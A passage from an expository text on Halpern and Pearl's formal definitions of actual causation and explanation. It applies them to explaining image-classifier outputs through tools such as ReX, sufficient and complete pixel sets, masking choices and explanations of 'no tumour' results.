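Schaffer also thinks that a statement naming only a cause and an effect is incomplete. Like Maslen, he adds an alternative to each, so a causal claim has the form "*c* rather than *C*\* causes *e* rather than *E*\*".

Suppose that Suzy steals a coconut cake from a shop and eats it. The cake has gone off and she falls ill. Did her theft of the cake make her ill? Her options might have included these:

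| What Suzy could have done | Result |
|---|---|
| Steal the coconut cake (what happened) | Ill |
| Buy the coconut cake and eat it | Ill |
| Steal a fresh bun and eat it | Well |

Someone who says that the theft made her ill may mean that stealing the cake rather than buying it caused her to be ill rather than well, which is false, or that stealing the cake rather than the bun did, which is true. Even the true claim is misleading if it suggests that her dishonesty was to blame.

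Halpern and Pearl's definitions do not require a speaker to choose an alternative. If a single variable has these three values, stealing the cake is a but-for cause, because at least one alternative would have left Suzy well. A listener who hears that the theft was a cause can't tell which alternative made it one unless the speaker also gives the witness. We also need to say which alternative we used when we hide part of a picture from an image classifier, because we have to put something else in its place.

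We could instead use two variables, one for what Suzy ate and one for whether she paid. Her illness depends on the first but not the second, so eating the cake is a cause and failing to pay is not. Splitting the variable makes the same distinction as naming the contrast. Either way, the claim is true or false only once we have chosen the variables and the alternatives. The equations then determine the answer, so anyone who disputes it has to dispute an equation or one of those choices.

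## Three arsonists: when a cause is an explanation, and for which situations

Someone who asks why something happened may learn nothing from a true answer about its cause. Suppose Mr Johansson has lung cancer because he worked for years in asbestos manufacturing. A friend who didn't know his job would find this informative. A colleague from the factory already knows where he worked, but may not know that asbestos causes cancer, and learning that would explain the illness to him. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors used this example to show that an explanation depends on what the person asking already knows. Halpern and Pearl built the same idea into a definition of explanation, which they published in 2005 alongside their definition of a cause.

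Roughly, Halpern and Pearl count a fact as an explanation if the person asking is not yet sure of it and it would be a cause of the outcome if true. The colleague knows the facts but is unsure about the equations. To cover cases like this, they also allow explanations to include general causal information. In most of their examples, though, the person knows the equations and is unsure only about the context.

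A single cause may also not be enough to explain an outcome. Suppose a wet forest will burn only if two arsonists each drop a match, and both do. Each match is a but-for cause of the fire, yet an investigator who hears only about the first arsonist will look for an accomplice.

### The 2005 definition

Let *K* be the set of contexts that the person asking considers possible. A fact or set of facts *X* = *x* is an explanation of an outcome φ relative to *K* if it meets four conditions:

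- EX1: φ occurs in every context in *K*, because the person already knows that it happened.
- EX2: In every context in *K* where *X* = *x* holds, it meets AC1 and AC2 for φ. In other words, it is a cause, possibly with some unnecessary facts added.
- EX3: No smaller set of facts from *X* = *x* meets EX2.
- EX4: *X* = *x* holds in some contexts in *K* but not in all of them.

Suppose an investigator knows that a dry forest burned down and that only the two arsonists could have started the fire. *K* then has three contexts, in which the first, the second or both dropped a match, and each match is an explanation. In the wet forest, the same knowledge leaves only one context, in which both arsonists dropped matches, so no explanation satisfies EX4. But if lightning could also have burned the wet forest, *K* may include contexts in which only one arsonist dropped a match and lightning burned the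 forest. That match was not a cause in those contexts, so only the two matches together explain the fire.

Some events have no explanation under this definition. Halpern and Pearl describe a television with sound but no picture. The viewer knows that a faulty picture tube could be the reason, but also that the picture sometimes disappears for unknown reasons while the tube is working. If the tube is faulty and the unknown reasons are also present, the tube is not a cause, because a working tube would not bring the picture back. EX2 therefore fails, and the missing picture is inexplicable. But if we add a variable for the unknown reasons, that variable becomes an explanation. Halpern and Pearl compare this to invoking gods or naming a cluster of symptoms.

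EX2 covers only contexts in which the proposed explanation is already true. In his 2016 book *Actual Causality*, Halpern added a test of whether the same fact would have brought about the outcome in other contexts.

### Sufficient causes and the 2016 definition

Halpern first defines a *sufficient cause*. *X* = *x* is a sufficient cause of φ in (*M*, *u*) if

- SC1: *X* = *x* and φ both hold in (*M*, *u*);
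- SC2: at least one fact in *X* = *x* belongs to an actual cause of φ there;
- SC3: whichever context *u*′ of the model we choose, (*M*, *u*′) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*]φ;
- SC4: no smaller set of facts from *X* = *x* meets SC1, SC2 and SC3.

SC3 means that setting *X* = *x* would guarantee the outcome in any context. Without SC2, a fact could pass merely because the outcome was bound to happen anyway.

An explanation has to meet similar conditions, but only across the contexts in *K*. *X* = *x* is an explanation of φ relative to *K* if

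- EX1(a): in every context in *K* where *X* = *x* and φ both hold, at least one fact in *X* = *x* is part of an actual cause of φ;
- EX1(b): (*M*, *u*′) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*]φ for every context *u*′ in *K*;
- EX2: no smaller set of facts from *X* = *x* meets EX1;
- EX3: *X* = *x* and φ both hold in at least one context in *K*.

The old EX4 is now optional. An explanation is *nontrivial* if *K* also contains a context in which φ occurs but *X* = *x* does not hold, so someone who has observed φ doesn't already know the explanation. Without this restriction, a fire counts as an explanation of itself.

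Halpern (2025), in *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, applies the definition to lightning and a dropped match:

| What the person asking considers possible | What explains the fire |
|---|---|
| Dry forest, any combination of lightning and match | The lightning; also the match |
| Wet forest, any combination of lightning and match | The lightning and the match together |
| Wet forest, lightning certainly struck | The match |

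Causes follow the opposite pattern under the 2015 definition. In the dry forest, the lightning and the match are a cause only together, while in the wet forest each is a cause on its own. Either one explains the dry forest's fire, because either is enough to start it, but explaining the wet forest's fire takes both. The explanation in the last row is trivial, since anyone who sees a wet forest burning can infer that someone dropped a match.

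### The three arsonists

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, illustrate sufficient causes with three arsonists and three contexts:

- in *u*₁, one match is enough to burn down the forest, and arsonists 1 and 2 drop matches;
- in *u*₂, one match is enough, and all three drop matches;
- in *u*₃, two matches are necessary, and arsonists 1 and 3 drop them.

They claim that the matches of arsonists 1 and 2 are together a sufficient cause of the fire in *u*₁ and *u*₂. The pair meets SC1 in both contexts. It meets SC2 because the two matches form an actual cause in *u*₁, and all three matches form one in *u*₂. It meets SC3 because two matches burn the forest in every context.

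However, Chockler and Halpern do not check SC4, and the pair fails it. Without arsonist 2's match, arsonist 1's match still burns the forest in *u*₁ and *u*₂, where one match is enough, and in *u*₃, where arsonist 3 drops the second match. Arsonist 1's match is part of an actual cause in *u*₁ and *u*₂, and a but-for cause in *u*₃. It is therefore a sufficient cause by itself in all three contexts and an explanation relative to them, so arsonist 2's match is unnecessary.

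Each arsonist's match is an explanation by itself. Arsonist 1's is trivial, because he drops a match in every context and the person asking already knows that. Each explanation needs only one match because the forest burns in all three contexts. Making an arsonist drop a match doesn't stop the fire, so EX1(b) excludes nothing.

We can change this by adding a fourth context, *u*₄, which is not in Chockler and Halpern's example. In *u*₄, two matches are needed and nobody drops one.

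| | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₃ | *u*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches needed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Arsonists who drop one | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | None |
| Is there a fire? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there a fire if we make arsonist 1 drop a match? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there a fire if we make arsonists 1 and 2 drop matches? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Arsonist 1's match now fails EX1(b), because it would not burn the forest in *u*₄, and arsonist 2's match fails for the same reason. The two matches together satisfy EX1(b), and both are needed, so the pair is an explanation. The same is true of any other pair of the arsonists' matches.

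The new context changes what counts as enough to explain the fires in the other three, but not the fires themselves or their actual causes. Contexts without the outcome can therefore matter as much as contexts with it. The 2005 definition excludes *u*₄ because its EX1 admits only contexts with a fire.

### Explanations that usually hold

A fact rarely guarantees an outcome in every situation that someone considers possible. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *partial explanation* for models in which each context has a probability. Its *goodness* is a pair of numbers (α, β):

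- α is the probability that the proposed explanation contains part of an actual cause, given that the explanation and the outcome both hold;
- β is the probability that the outcome would occur if we made the explanation true.

Strictly, these are minimum values that the explanation must reach, and no smaller set of facts may reach them too.

Suppose *u*₁ has probability 0.5, *u*₂ and *u*₃ have 0.2 each, and *u*₄ has 0.1. Arsonist 1's match is part of an actual cause whenever he drops one and the forest burns, so α = 1. Making him drop a match would lead to a fire in every context except *u*₄, so β = 0.9. His match is a partial explanation with goodness (1, 0.9), while the matches of arsonists 1 and 2 together have goodness (1, 1).

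We can also compare full explanations by how likely they are to be true. The probability of a fire is 0.9. Given a fire, the probability that arsonists 1 and 2 both dropped matches is 0.7/0.9, or 78 per cent. For arsonists 1 and 3 it is 44 per cent, and for arsonists 2 and 3 it is 22 per cent. By this standard, the first pair is the best explanation.

Halpern and Pearl's 2005 paper measured the goodness of an explanation with a single number, which resembles α. In an example from Gärdenfors, Victoria has a tan, and someone suggests that she got it on holiday in the Canary Islands. Suppose there are 100 equally likely cases in which she goes there. In 72 it is sunny and she gets a tan there, in 8 it is overcast and she gets one at a salon, and in the other 20 she gets no tan. The holiday caused the tan in 72 of the 80 cases in which she has one, so its goodness as an explanation is 72/80,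 or 0.9.

*Explanatory power* measures how strongly the fact would have led us to expect the outcome before we observed it. Gärdenfors's measure starts from the probability of the outcome given the explanation, which here is 80/100, or 0.8. Halpern and Pearl count only the cases in which the holiday caused the tan, which gives 72/100, or 0.72. The difference matters more when a barometer falls before rain. Rain is likely when the barometer has fallen, so the fall has high explanatory power by Gärdenfors's measure. It has none by Halpern and Pearl's, because making the barometer rise would not stop the rain.

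A fact can do well by one standard and badly by another. Oxygen is almost certain to be present, and its presence is a very good partial explanation of a forest fire, but learning that it is present hardly makes a fire more likely. More detailed explanations tend to have greater explanatory power but are less likely to be true. Halpern and Pearl do not say how to weigh explanatory power against probability.

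### Why this rather than that

People often ask why one thing happened rather than another. When a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly answered, "That's where the money is." The answer explains why he robbed banks rather than shops, but not why he was a robber at all.

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, extends Halpern and Pearl's definitions to such questions. He calls what happened the *fact* and what the person had in mind instead the *foil*. One of his examples is a program that identifies small creatures by five features. It answers "bee" or "fly" only if all five match these descriptions:

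| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

The program also recognizes spiders and beetles, and answers "unknown" for anything else. If someone asks why it called a picture a bee, each of the five features is a but-for cause, because changing any one of them would change the answer. If they ask why it said "bee" rather than "fly", only the stinger and the number of wings matter.

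Miller takes this from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who said the answer must cite a difference between what led to the fact and what would have led to the foil. Miller's contrastive cause is therefore a pair of settings of the same variables, such as four wings and two wings. The first must be part of a cause of the fact, and the second must be part of a cause of the foil in some altered version of the model. Miller needs the altered version because changing only the wings would make the program answer "unknown". It answers "fly" only if we also remove the stinger.

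Lipton argued that "Why a bee rather than a fly?" does not just mean "Why a bee, and why not a fly?", because we can answer the first question while knowing much less. Someone who knew only the number of wings could not give all the causes of the answer "bee", but could still say that the answer was "bee" rather than "fly" because the insect had four wings instead of two.

People may also compare two outcomes that both happened, as when the program calls one picture a bee and another a fly. In a study that Miller mentions, clinicians wanted to see earlier patients whose symptoms were similar but whose diagnoses might differ. The two outcomes may also come from different causal models. For example, someone might ask why a program's answer to the same picture changed after an update, and the difference could lie in an equation.

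Contrastive explanations can inherit faults from the definition they are based on. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, give the example of a forest that burns if lightning strikes, or if someone drops a match where benzine has been spilled. The person asking knows that lightning struck, and that nobody dropped a match unless there was benzine. By Miller's definition, one explanation of why there was a fire rather than no fire is that nobody dropped a match rather than somebody dropping one. That explanation is absurd, because a dropped match could only have helped to start the fire.

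The absurdity comes from combining the 2005 definition of explanation with the 2015 definition of a cause. When a match and benzine are also present, lightning is only part of a cause under the 2015 definition, so it fails the 2005 paper's EX2. "Lightning and no match" passes because it applies only when nobody dropped a match, so the absence of a match becomes part of an explanation. Under the 2005 definition of a cause, lightning alone would pass, and EX3 would exclude the missing match as unnecessary. McAreavey and Liu instead replace the 2005 definition of explanation with the 2016 one, which also removes the absurd answer.

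### What an explanation of an AI system has to include

The mail filter flags emails that contain a link and come from an unknown sender. If *K* contains only emails from unknown senders, the link explains a flag by itself. If *K* also contains emails from friends, the explanation must include both the link and the unknown sender. Both explanations are correct, but someone who hears only "because of the link" can't tell which emails the speaker had in mind, and may expect the filter to flag a friend's message too.

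To check an explanation of an AI system's output, we therefore need to know the variables in the model, the alternatives considered for each, the other variables held fixed when testing for a cause, and the contexts in *K*. The choice of variables limits the possible answers, because an explanation can use only the variables in the model. It can also make an explanation too easy to find, as with the television. If a researcher names whatever inside a network produces an odd answer, the named thing may meet every condition while adding little to our understanding of why the answer occurred.

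A language model has far too many possible inputs to list, so we have to describe the contexts in *K* by a rule, such as "all questions of this form". *Complexity Results for Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (Eiter and Lukasiewicz, 2003) shows that such a rule can be exponentially shorter than a list, but makes it much harder to determine whether something is an explanation.

A trained network presents another difficulty, because someone who has its weights already has, in a sense, all the information. Halpern discusses the same problem in mathematics. One explanation of why 4373 is the sum of two squares is that it is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. This could not have been otherwise, so a person who knew all of mathematics would learn nothing from it. Halpern therefore lets *K* include impossible situations, such as one in which 4373 is not prime, if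 the person asking has not ruled them out. *K* could likewise represent what is known by an engineer who has a network's weights but hasn't worked out what follows from them.

In a related distinction, the philosopher James Woodward calls a causal claim more *stable* the more changes in background conditions it survives. The claim that a link leads to a flag survives changes to an email's length, date and subject, but not a change of sender. If the filter flagged all emails with links, the claim would survive a change of sender too. An unstable claim can still be true of a particular email, but it is less useful for predicting what the filter will do with the next one. Listing the contexts in *K* shows which changes a claim is supposed to survive.

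### Can a narrow enough *K* explain anything?

If an explanation only has to hold across *K*, someone could choose *K* to suit the explanation they want. If *K* contains only the actual context, EX1(b) is met automatically, because setting facts to the values they already have leaves the outcome unchanged. Any fact that is part of an actual cause then becomes an explanation. One match explains the fire in a wet forest that needed two, and so does oxygen if the model includes it. But however narrow *K* is, as long as it includes the actual context, the falling barometer does not explain the rain, because EX1(a) requires part of an actual cause.

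That protection disappears if *K* leaves out the actual context. Suzy and Billy both threw rocks, and Suzy's broke the bottle. Suppose *K* contains only a context in which Billy threw and Suzy did not. Billy's throw then explains the shattering relative to *K*, even though it did not cause it. As a remedy, Halpern and Pearl suggest requiring that the explanation be true and that *K* include the actual context. They leave the first requirement out of the definition but say that adding it would hardly affect their discussion. They note that the second would make *K* represent what the person knows rather than merely believes. An explanation of what an AI model actually did should meet both requirements.

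Another reply is that the speaker isn't free to choose *K*, because it has to represent what the person asking considers possible. Halpern accepts that a poor choice would produce "explanations" that are useless to that person. If an investigator already knows about one arsonist, the other arsonist's match can properly explain the fire by itself, but the same answer would mislead someone who knows about neither. This works well when we know who is asking and what they know, but a company that publishes explanations for thousands of customers may not know either of these things.

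The philosopher Jan Borner makes it harder for an explanation to qualify merely because *K* is narrow. In the benzine example, the 2016 definition allows the match to explain the fire without the benzine, since the person asking can infer that benzine was there. McAreavey and Liu report Borner's objection that such explanations are like riddles, giving people the fewest possible clues. The match also passes EX1(b) too easily, because lightning strikes in every context in *K* and the forest burns whatever anyone does with matches. Borner requires a sufficient cause, which must guarantee the outcome in every context of the model, and lets the speaker omit only the parts that are true in every context in *K*. The explanation is then the match and the benzine together. McAreavey and Liu point out that this requirement may be too strict, because even a very unlikely context can rule out an explanation.

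Partial explanations avoid that problem. We can choose a broad *K* before looking for an explanation, and then report how often the explanation holds. Arsonist 1's match is a full explanation relative to the first three contexts, but its β is 0.9 relative to all four, which shows that in some situations his match would not have been enough. β still depends on the probabilities of the contexts. If *u*₄ had a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.1, β would fall to 0.4, even with the same equations.

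## An image classifier: which pixels explain the label

An image classifier takes the colours of thousands of pixels and returns a label such as "cat", usually with a *confidence* between 0 and 1. Many tools explain the label by marking part of the picture, such as the cat's head. Halpern and Pearl's definitions give this kind of explanation an exact meaning if we treat the classifier as a causal model.

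### A model with two layers

Chockler and Halpern use one variable for each pixel and one for the label. The context sets the pixels, which determine the label. Each context is therefore a picture, so *K* is a set of pictures. If the proposed explanation is a cat's head, its β is the share of pictures that the classifier would call "cat" if we pasted the head onto them.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, use a simpler model to explain the label of a single picture. Each pixel variable is 1 if we show the pixel and 0 if we hide it by replacing its colour with a *masking value*. The output *O* is 1 if the classifier gives the resulting picture the same label as the original, and 0 otherwise. Let *u*ₛ be the context that shows every pixel and *u*ₕ the context that hides every pixel.

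These causal models can represent overdetermination but not preemption. Suppose either a cat's ears or its tail is enough for the label. Hiding both removes the label, so both are part of a cause. But the part of the network that detects ears may also switch off the part that detects tails. The causal model has no variable for that, so the ears and the tail play the same role in it, just as Suzy's and Billy's throws do in a model whose only variables are the two throws and the bottle.

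### When sufficiency is enough

Variables are *causally independent* if setting some of them never changes the others. Chockler and Halpern assume this about pixels, though they say it is generally untrue in practice. For example, if some pixels show a cat's ear, the pixels below them probably show an eye. The assumption fails for questions about the cat itself, but it is easier to defend for questions about the image file, because we can edit one pixel in a file without changing the rest.

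With independent pixels, one of the conditions for a sufficient cause takes care of itself. SC2 requires at least one fact in the proposed explanation to be part of an actual cause. Chockler and Halpern prove that SC2 follows from the other three conditions if

- (a) the input variables are causally independent;
- (b) every combination of their values occurs in some context;
- (c) they include every variable that directly affects the outcome;
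- (d) some combination of their values would prevent the outcome;
- (e) the proposed explanation contains only input variables.

A classifier meets (b) because we can give it any picture, and (c) because its only input is pixels. It meets (d) unless it gives every picture the same label.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose that a patch of pixels guarantees the label "cat". By (d), we can remove the label by changing enough pixels. Choose a smallest group that does this. It must include a pixel from the patch, because otherwise the patch would be intact and the label would remain. Changing the whole group removes the label, but changing only part of it does not. Holding other pixels fixed makes no difference, because the pixels are independent, so changing some doesn't change the others. The group is therefore an actual cause that includes a pixel from the patch.

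Chockler and Halpern also show that, without independence, a variable can guarantee an outcome without being part of an actual cause of it. Their example has the same equations as a camera that copies pixel *B* into pixel *A*, with a classifier that answers "active" if either is on. When both are on, *A* guarantees the label, but turning *A* off leaves *B* on, so the label stays. Turning *B* off also turns *A* off, and the label disappears. *B* is therefore a cause by itself, and *A* is not part of an actual cause because adding it to *B* would be unnecessary.

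A picture can have several explanations. Chockler and Halpern mention a cat that a classifier could recognise from its ears and nose, from its tail and hind paws, or from its front paws and fur. In 2021, Mothilal and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, under which an explanation must contain a whole actual cause in every context, not just part of one. Chockler and Halpern test this rule on an election with three voters, in which a candidate needs only one vote. By Halpern's definition, each person's vote explains the victory. By the stricter rule, only the three votes together explain it, because they are the only actual cause when all three people vote for the candidate. The stricter rule would also combine the cat's three explanations into one.

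### How ReX searches

A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 50,176 pixels. The number of ways to hide some of them has more than 15,000 digits, so nobody can test them all. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, present a tool called ReX that searches for an approximate answer. It needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, summarise the method, which works roughly as follows:

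1. Split the picture at random into four parts.
2. Make a copy for each combination of shown and hidden parts, filling the hidden parts with the masking value.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and note which copies keep the original label.
4. Give each part a score for its responsibility for the label.
5. Split the parts that helped to keep the label into smaller parts, and repeat steps 2 to 4 on those.
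6. Start again from a different random split, and combine the scores from all the runs into a ranking of the pixels.
7. Hide the whole picture, then reveal pixels in order of rank until the label returns.

ReX makes 20 runs by default. The number of classifier queries it needs grows at most in proportion to 2ˢ × *n* × *N*, where *s* is the number of parts in each split, *n* is the number of pixels and *N* is the number of runs.

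*You Only Explain Once* (2023) describes the scoring in step 4. If a part alone is enough for the label, each of its pixels scores 1. If the smallest set of parts that is enough has five members, each pixel in those parts scores 1/5. These scores differ slightly from the degree of responsibility that Chockler and Halpern defined. Suppose a picture keeps its label only when both of its left-hand quarters are visible. Each quarter is then a but-for cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1, but the scoring rule gives each 1/2. But ReX uses the scores only to decide the order in which it reveals pixels, and it uses the classifier to check that the final set is enough. A poor ranking therefore makes the set larger than necessary but can't make it insufficient. Even with a good ranking, the set may not be minimal, because a pixel revealed early may turn out to be unnecessary.

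In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) apply a similar search to 32 crashes of a simulated self-driving car. Instead of hiding pixels, they remove obstacles and check whether the car still hits the same obstacle. For tracks with 15 obstacles, the median explanation had three, and the search took as few as 399 simulation runs, compared with 1,152 for an exhaustive search.

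### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

Kelly and Chockler distinguish three kinds of explanation. Let *X* be a set of pixel variables.

- *X* is *sufficient* if (*M*, *u*ₕ) ⊨ [*X* ← 1](*O* = 1). Showing only these pixels keeps the label.
- *X* is *necessary* if (*M*, *u*ₛ) ⊨ [*X* ← 0](*O* = 0). Hiding only these pixels changes the label.
- *X* is *complete* if it is both sufficient and necessary.

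In each case, no smaller set of pixels from *X* may meet the same condition. A picture with two pixels, *A* and *B*, shows how the three differ:

| | Either pixel is enough for the label | The label needs both pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | *A*; also *B* | *A* and *B* together |
| Necessary | *A* and *B* together | *A*; also *B* |
| Complete | *A* and *B* together | *A* and *B* together |

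The two columns correspond to the dry forest and the wet forest. The necessary sets are the actual causes under the 2015 definition, and the sufficient sets match the explanations. In one lemma, Kelly and Chockler also equate the sufficient sets with actual causes. The first column is a counterexample, because *A* is sufficient there but is not an actual cause by itself.

One might expect a sufficient set to remain sufficient when we reveal more of the picture. Kelly and Chockler show that it may not. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, labelled a photograph "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46. A small set of pixels was enough for that label, but when they added a few more pixels from the same photograph, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. (They give the number of added pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another.)

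Chockler and Halpern suggest that the pixel sets existing tools find are explanations relative to a *K* made up of the original picture and all partly hidden versions of it. The ladybird's sufficient set is not an explanation relative to that *K*, because one of the partly hidden versions shows every pixel in the set but is labelled "eft". The set is an explanation only relative to a narrower *K*, such as one that contains just the original picture and the fully hidden one. Kelly and Chockler therefore also define a stricter kind of sufficient set, which must keep the label in every context in a chosen *K*.

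A sufficient set may also keep the label with very little confidence. ResNet50 labelled one picture "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but its confidence on the sufficient set was only 0.04. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user require a given fraction δ of the original confidence. They also look for *1-complete* sets, which are complete and reproduce the original confidence exactly, or in practice to four decimal places. They call the extra pixels needed to match the original confidence *adjustment pixels*. In the washbasin picture, ResNet50's confidence on a complete set was 0.757, and adding the adjustment pixels lowered it to 0.6. The resulting 1-complete set covered 82 per cent of the picture.

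The new label the classifier gives after we hide a complete set can also be informative. It relabelled the washbasin "toilet seat" and the ladybird "leaf beetle". When Kelly and Chockler hid the complete set of a colobus monkey, the label changed to "guenon", another monkey. They infer that the classifier was using the muzzle to tell the two apart.

They tested three classifiers, ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t, on about 4,000 pictures from ImageNet and on the PascalVOC and ECSSD picture collections. Computing all the kinds of explanation took about 6 seconds per picture for ResNet50 and MobileNet, and about 16 seconds for Swin_t. They also replaced ReX's ranking of the pixels with rankings from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a picture, and from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from inside the network.

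| Source of the ranking | Average size of a sufficient set | Average size of a 1-complete set |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 2,173 pixels (4% of the picture) | 53% |
| LIME | 7,037 pixels (14%) | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 2,561 pixels on ResNet50; 30,465 on Swin_t | 59% |

ReX found the smallest sufficient sets overall, but all three rankings led to 1-complete sets of similar size. Keeping the label takes about 4 per cent of the picture, and keeping the confidence as well takes about half. These figures are approximate because deciding whether a set of pixels meets any of the definitions is co-NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time.

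### Explaining "no tumour"

A classifier for brain tumours usually outputs "no tumour", and a doctor may want to know why. Chockler and Halpern argue that the same definition covers this case. An explanation is a set of pixels whose values make "no tumour" very likely, and at least one of those pixels must belong to a group that we could change to get the output "tumour".

Both measures can give absurd results because tumours are rare. Suppose 5 in 1,000 scans show a tumour, and consider one dark pixel from a healthy scan. Making that pixel dark in every scan would hardly change any labels, so its β is about 0.995. Its α is also high, because in most healthy scans we could produce the answer "tumour" by changing this pixel along with some others. By both measures, this one pixel explains almost perfectly why there is no tumour.

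Chockler and Halpern suggest taking the probabilities from scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. If 40 in 100 of those scans show a tumour, the dark pixel's β falls to about 0.6. To reach a β near 1, an explanation has to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites, with values that rule out a tumour at each.

If that is more than a doctor wants, we can accept a lower β, or choose a *K* in which every unsuspicious region is blank. The explanation then covers only the most suspicious regions, much as a radiologist might point to them and say why they are harmless. We can also use the fact that tumours appear light on these scans. A grid of dark grey patches, too close together for even the smallest tumour to fit between them, would show that there isn't one. The same approach wouldn't explain why a picture contains no cat,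 because cats come in many colours.

Tools that hide pixels also have trouble explaining absences. If the classifier answers "no tumour" even when the whole scan is hidden, it needs no pixels to give that answer, so the sufficient set is empty. There is also no obvious way to rank the pixels, since a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain. In 2024, Chockler and Halpern wrote that no existing tool could explain absences. The documentation for ReX lists a 2025 paper, *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, that uses ReX's explanations to do so.

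Kelly and colleagues instead look for a small change that would turn "no tumour" into "tumour". Their program finds the most similar scan that the classifier labelled "tumour" and takes the pixel values from ReX's explanation of that label. It then places a small rectangle on the scan labelled "no tumour" and changes the pixels inside it step by step towards those values. If the label doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle. They tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled negative. The altered pictures stayed closer to the originals than ones made by image-generating models.

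The altered pixels show what would have led to the other answer, so the result is a but-for claim with a stated alternative. The change need not look like a tumour. If a medically meaningless change makes the classifier answer "tumour", the classifier has a fault, and the method is meant to reveal such faults.

### What replaces a hidden pixel

We can't remove a pixel from a picture, only give it another value. So the claim that some pixels were enough for the label means that they were enough when the other pixels were set to particular values. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) points out that the value ReX uses to mask pixels need not look black, because ReX applies it after the classifier's preprocessing. It also concedes that almost every partly masked picture is unlike those the classifier was trained on.

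The choice of filling can change the explanation completely. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show a photograph of an ibex, a kind of wild goat, with sufficient sets for four masking values. The classifier labels all four sets "ibex", but none of them includes any part of the animal. The same happens with a platypus. We can't tell from the sufficient set alone whether the classifier recognises an ibex partly by its surroundings or whether those pixels look like an ibex to it only against that filling.

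Their proposed remedy hides part of the picture inside the network instead. It works on convolutional networks, in which each unit in a layer receives input from a small window of the layer before. The program receives the picture and a mask that marks which pixels to ignore. After each layer, the program calculates what fraction of each unit's window was visible. If the fraction is no higher than a chosen threshold, the program sets the unit's activity to zero, so the ignored region has no influence on later layers. If the mask hides nothing, the network behaves exactly as it would without the mask.

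Chanchal and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. Some windows contain both visible and ignored pixels, so a little information can leak through. The program also needs access to the inside of the network. The method still replaces some values with zero, so the choice of a masking value has moved from the picture to the activations, although they present the method as removing the need for one.

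They compared the method with four masking values on 150 pictures from each of three collections. The table gives the average size of ReX's sufficient sets on ImageNet when the sets had to keep 90 per cent of the original confidence:

| What replaces the hidden pixels | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-V2 | RegNetY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum value | 20.3% | 18.3% | 10.2% |
| Maximum value | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9.7% |
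| Zero | 11.0% | 17.4% | 6.3% |
| Average value | 13.0% | 17.4% | 6.7% |
| Deactivation inside the network | 23.8% | 26.7% | 15.9% |

On ResNet-50, the sets were twice as large when the masking value was the maximum as when it was zero. The location of the pixels changed too. Chanchal and colleagues scored overlap from 0, for sets with nothing in common, to 1, for identical sets. For ReX on ImageNet, sets from different masking values had an average overlap of 0.50 on ResNet-50, 0.56 on RegNetY and 0.65 on EfficientNet-V2.

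Chanchal and colleagues pasted each set of pixels onto 100 solid-coloured backgrounds and 100 pictures of other things to find out which sets depend least on their filling. They define a set's *robustness* as the share of backgrounds on which the classifier still gives the original label. This is the β of a partial explanation, with *K* as the set of backgrounds and each background equally likely. They report that their method's robustness was on average 30 to 40 per cent better than that of other methods. None of the four masking values was consistently the best.

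Part of this advantage may come from size, because a larger patch is more likely to keep its label. The advantage on solid colours was clearest on EfficientNet-V2 and RegNetY, where the new method's sets were also at least 40 per cent larger than those from any masking value.

Robustness was much lower on real pictures, only about 20 per cent for the new method, even for sets that kept at least 90 per cent of the original confidence. A set of pixels can therefore be sufficient by Kelly and Chockler's definition and still fail to produce the label on about four out of five other pictures. A solid colour doesn't strongly favour any label, so a small patch can determine the label, but in a real picture the patch has to outweigh the rest of the image.

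### Tests with known causes

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a photograph's label in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a tool has found it. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* avoids this problem by training networks to compute logical formulas, such as "*A* and *B*, or *C*". Since the formula is known, a program can calculate each input's true degree of responsibility and compare it with an explanation tool's score.

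An earlier benchmark counted an input as relevant only if changing it would change the result. Under that rule, neither input to "*A* or *B*" is relevant when both are true. The degree of responsibility is 1/2 for each, which fits the view that both matter.

The paper tests a version of ReX for such formulas, called B-ReX. It scores an input by how many other inputs it must hide before the result depends on that input, much like the original definition of responsibility. The table shows how far each tool's scores were from the true ones, with 0 for a perfect match. Each figure is an average over ten random formulas with ten variables.

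| Tool | Formulas with only "and" and "or" | Formulas that may also have "not" and "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelShap | 0.206 | 0.303 |

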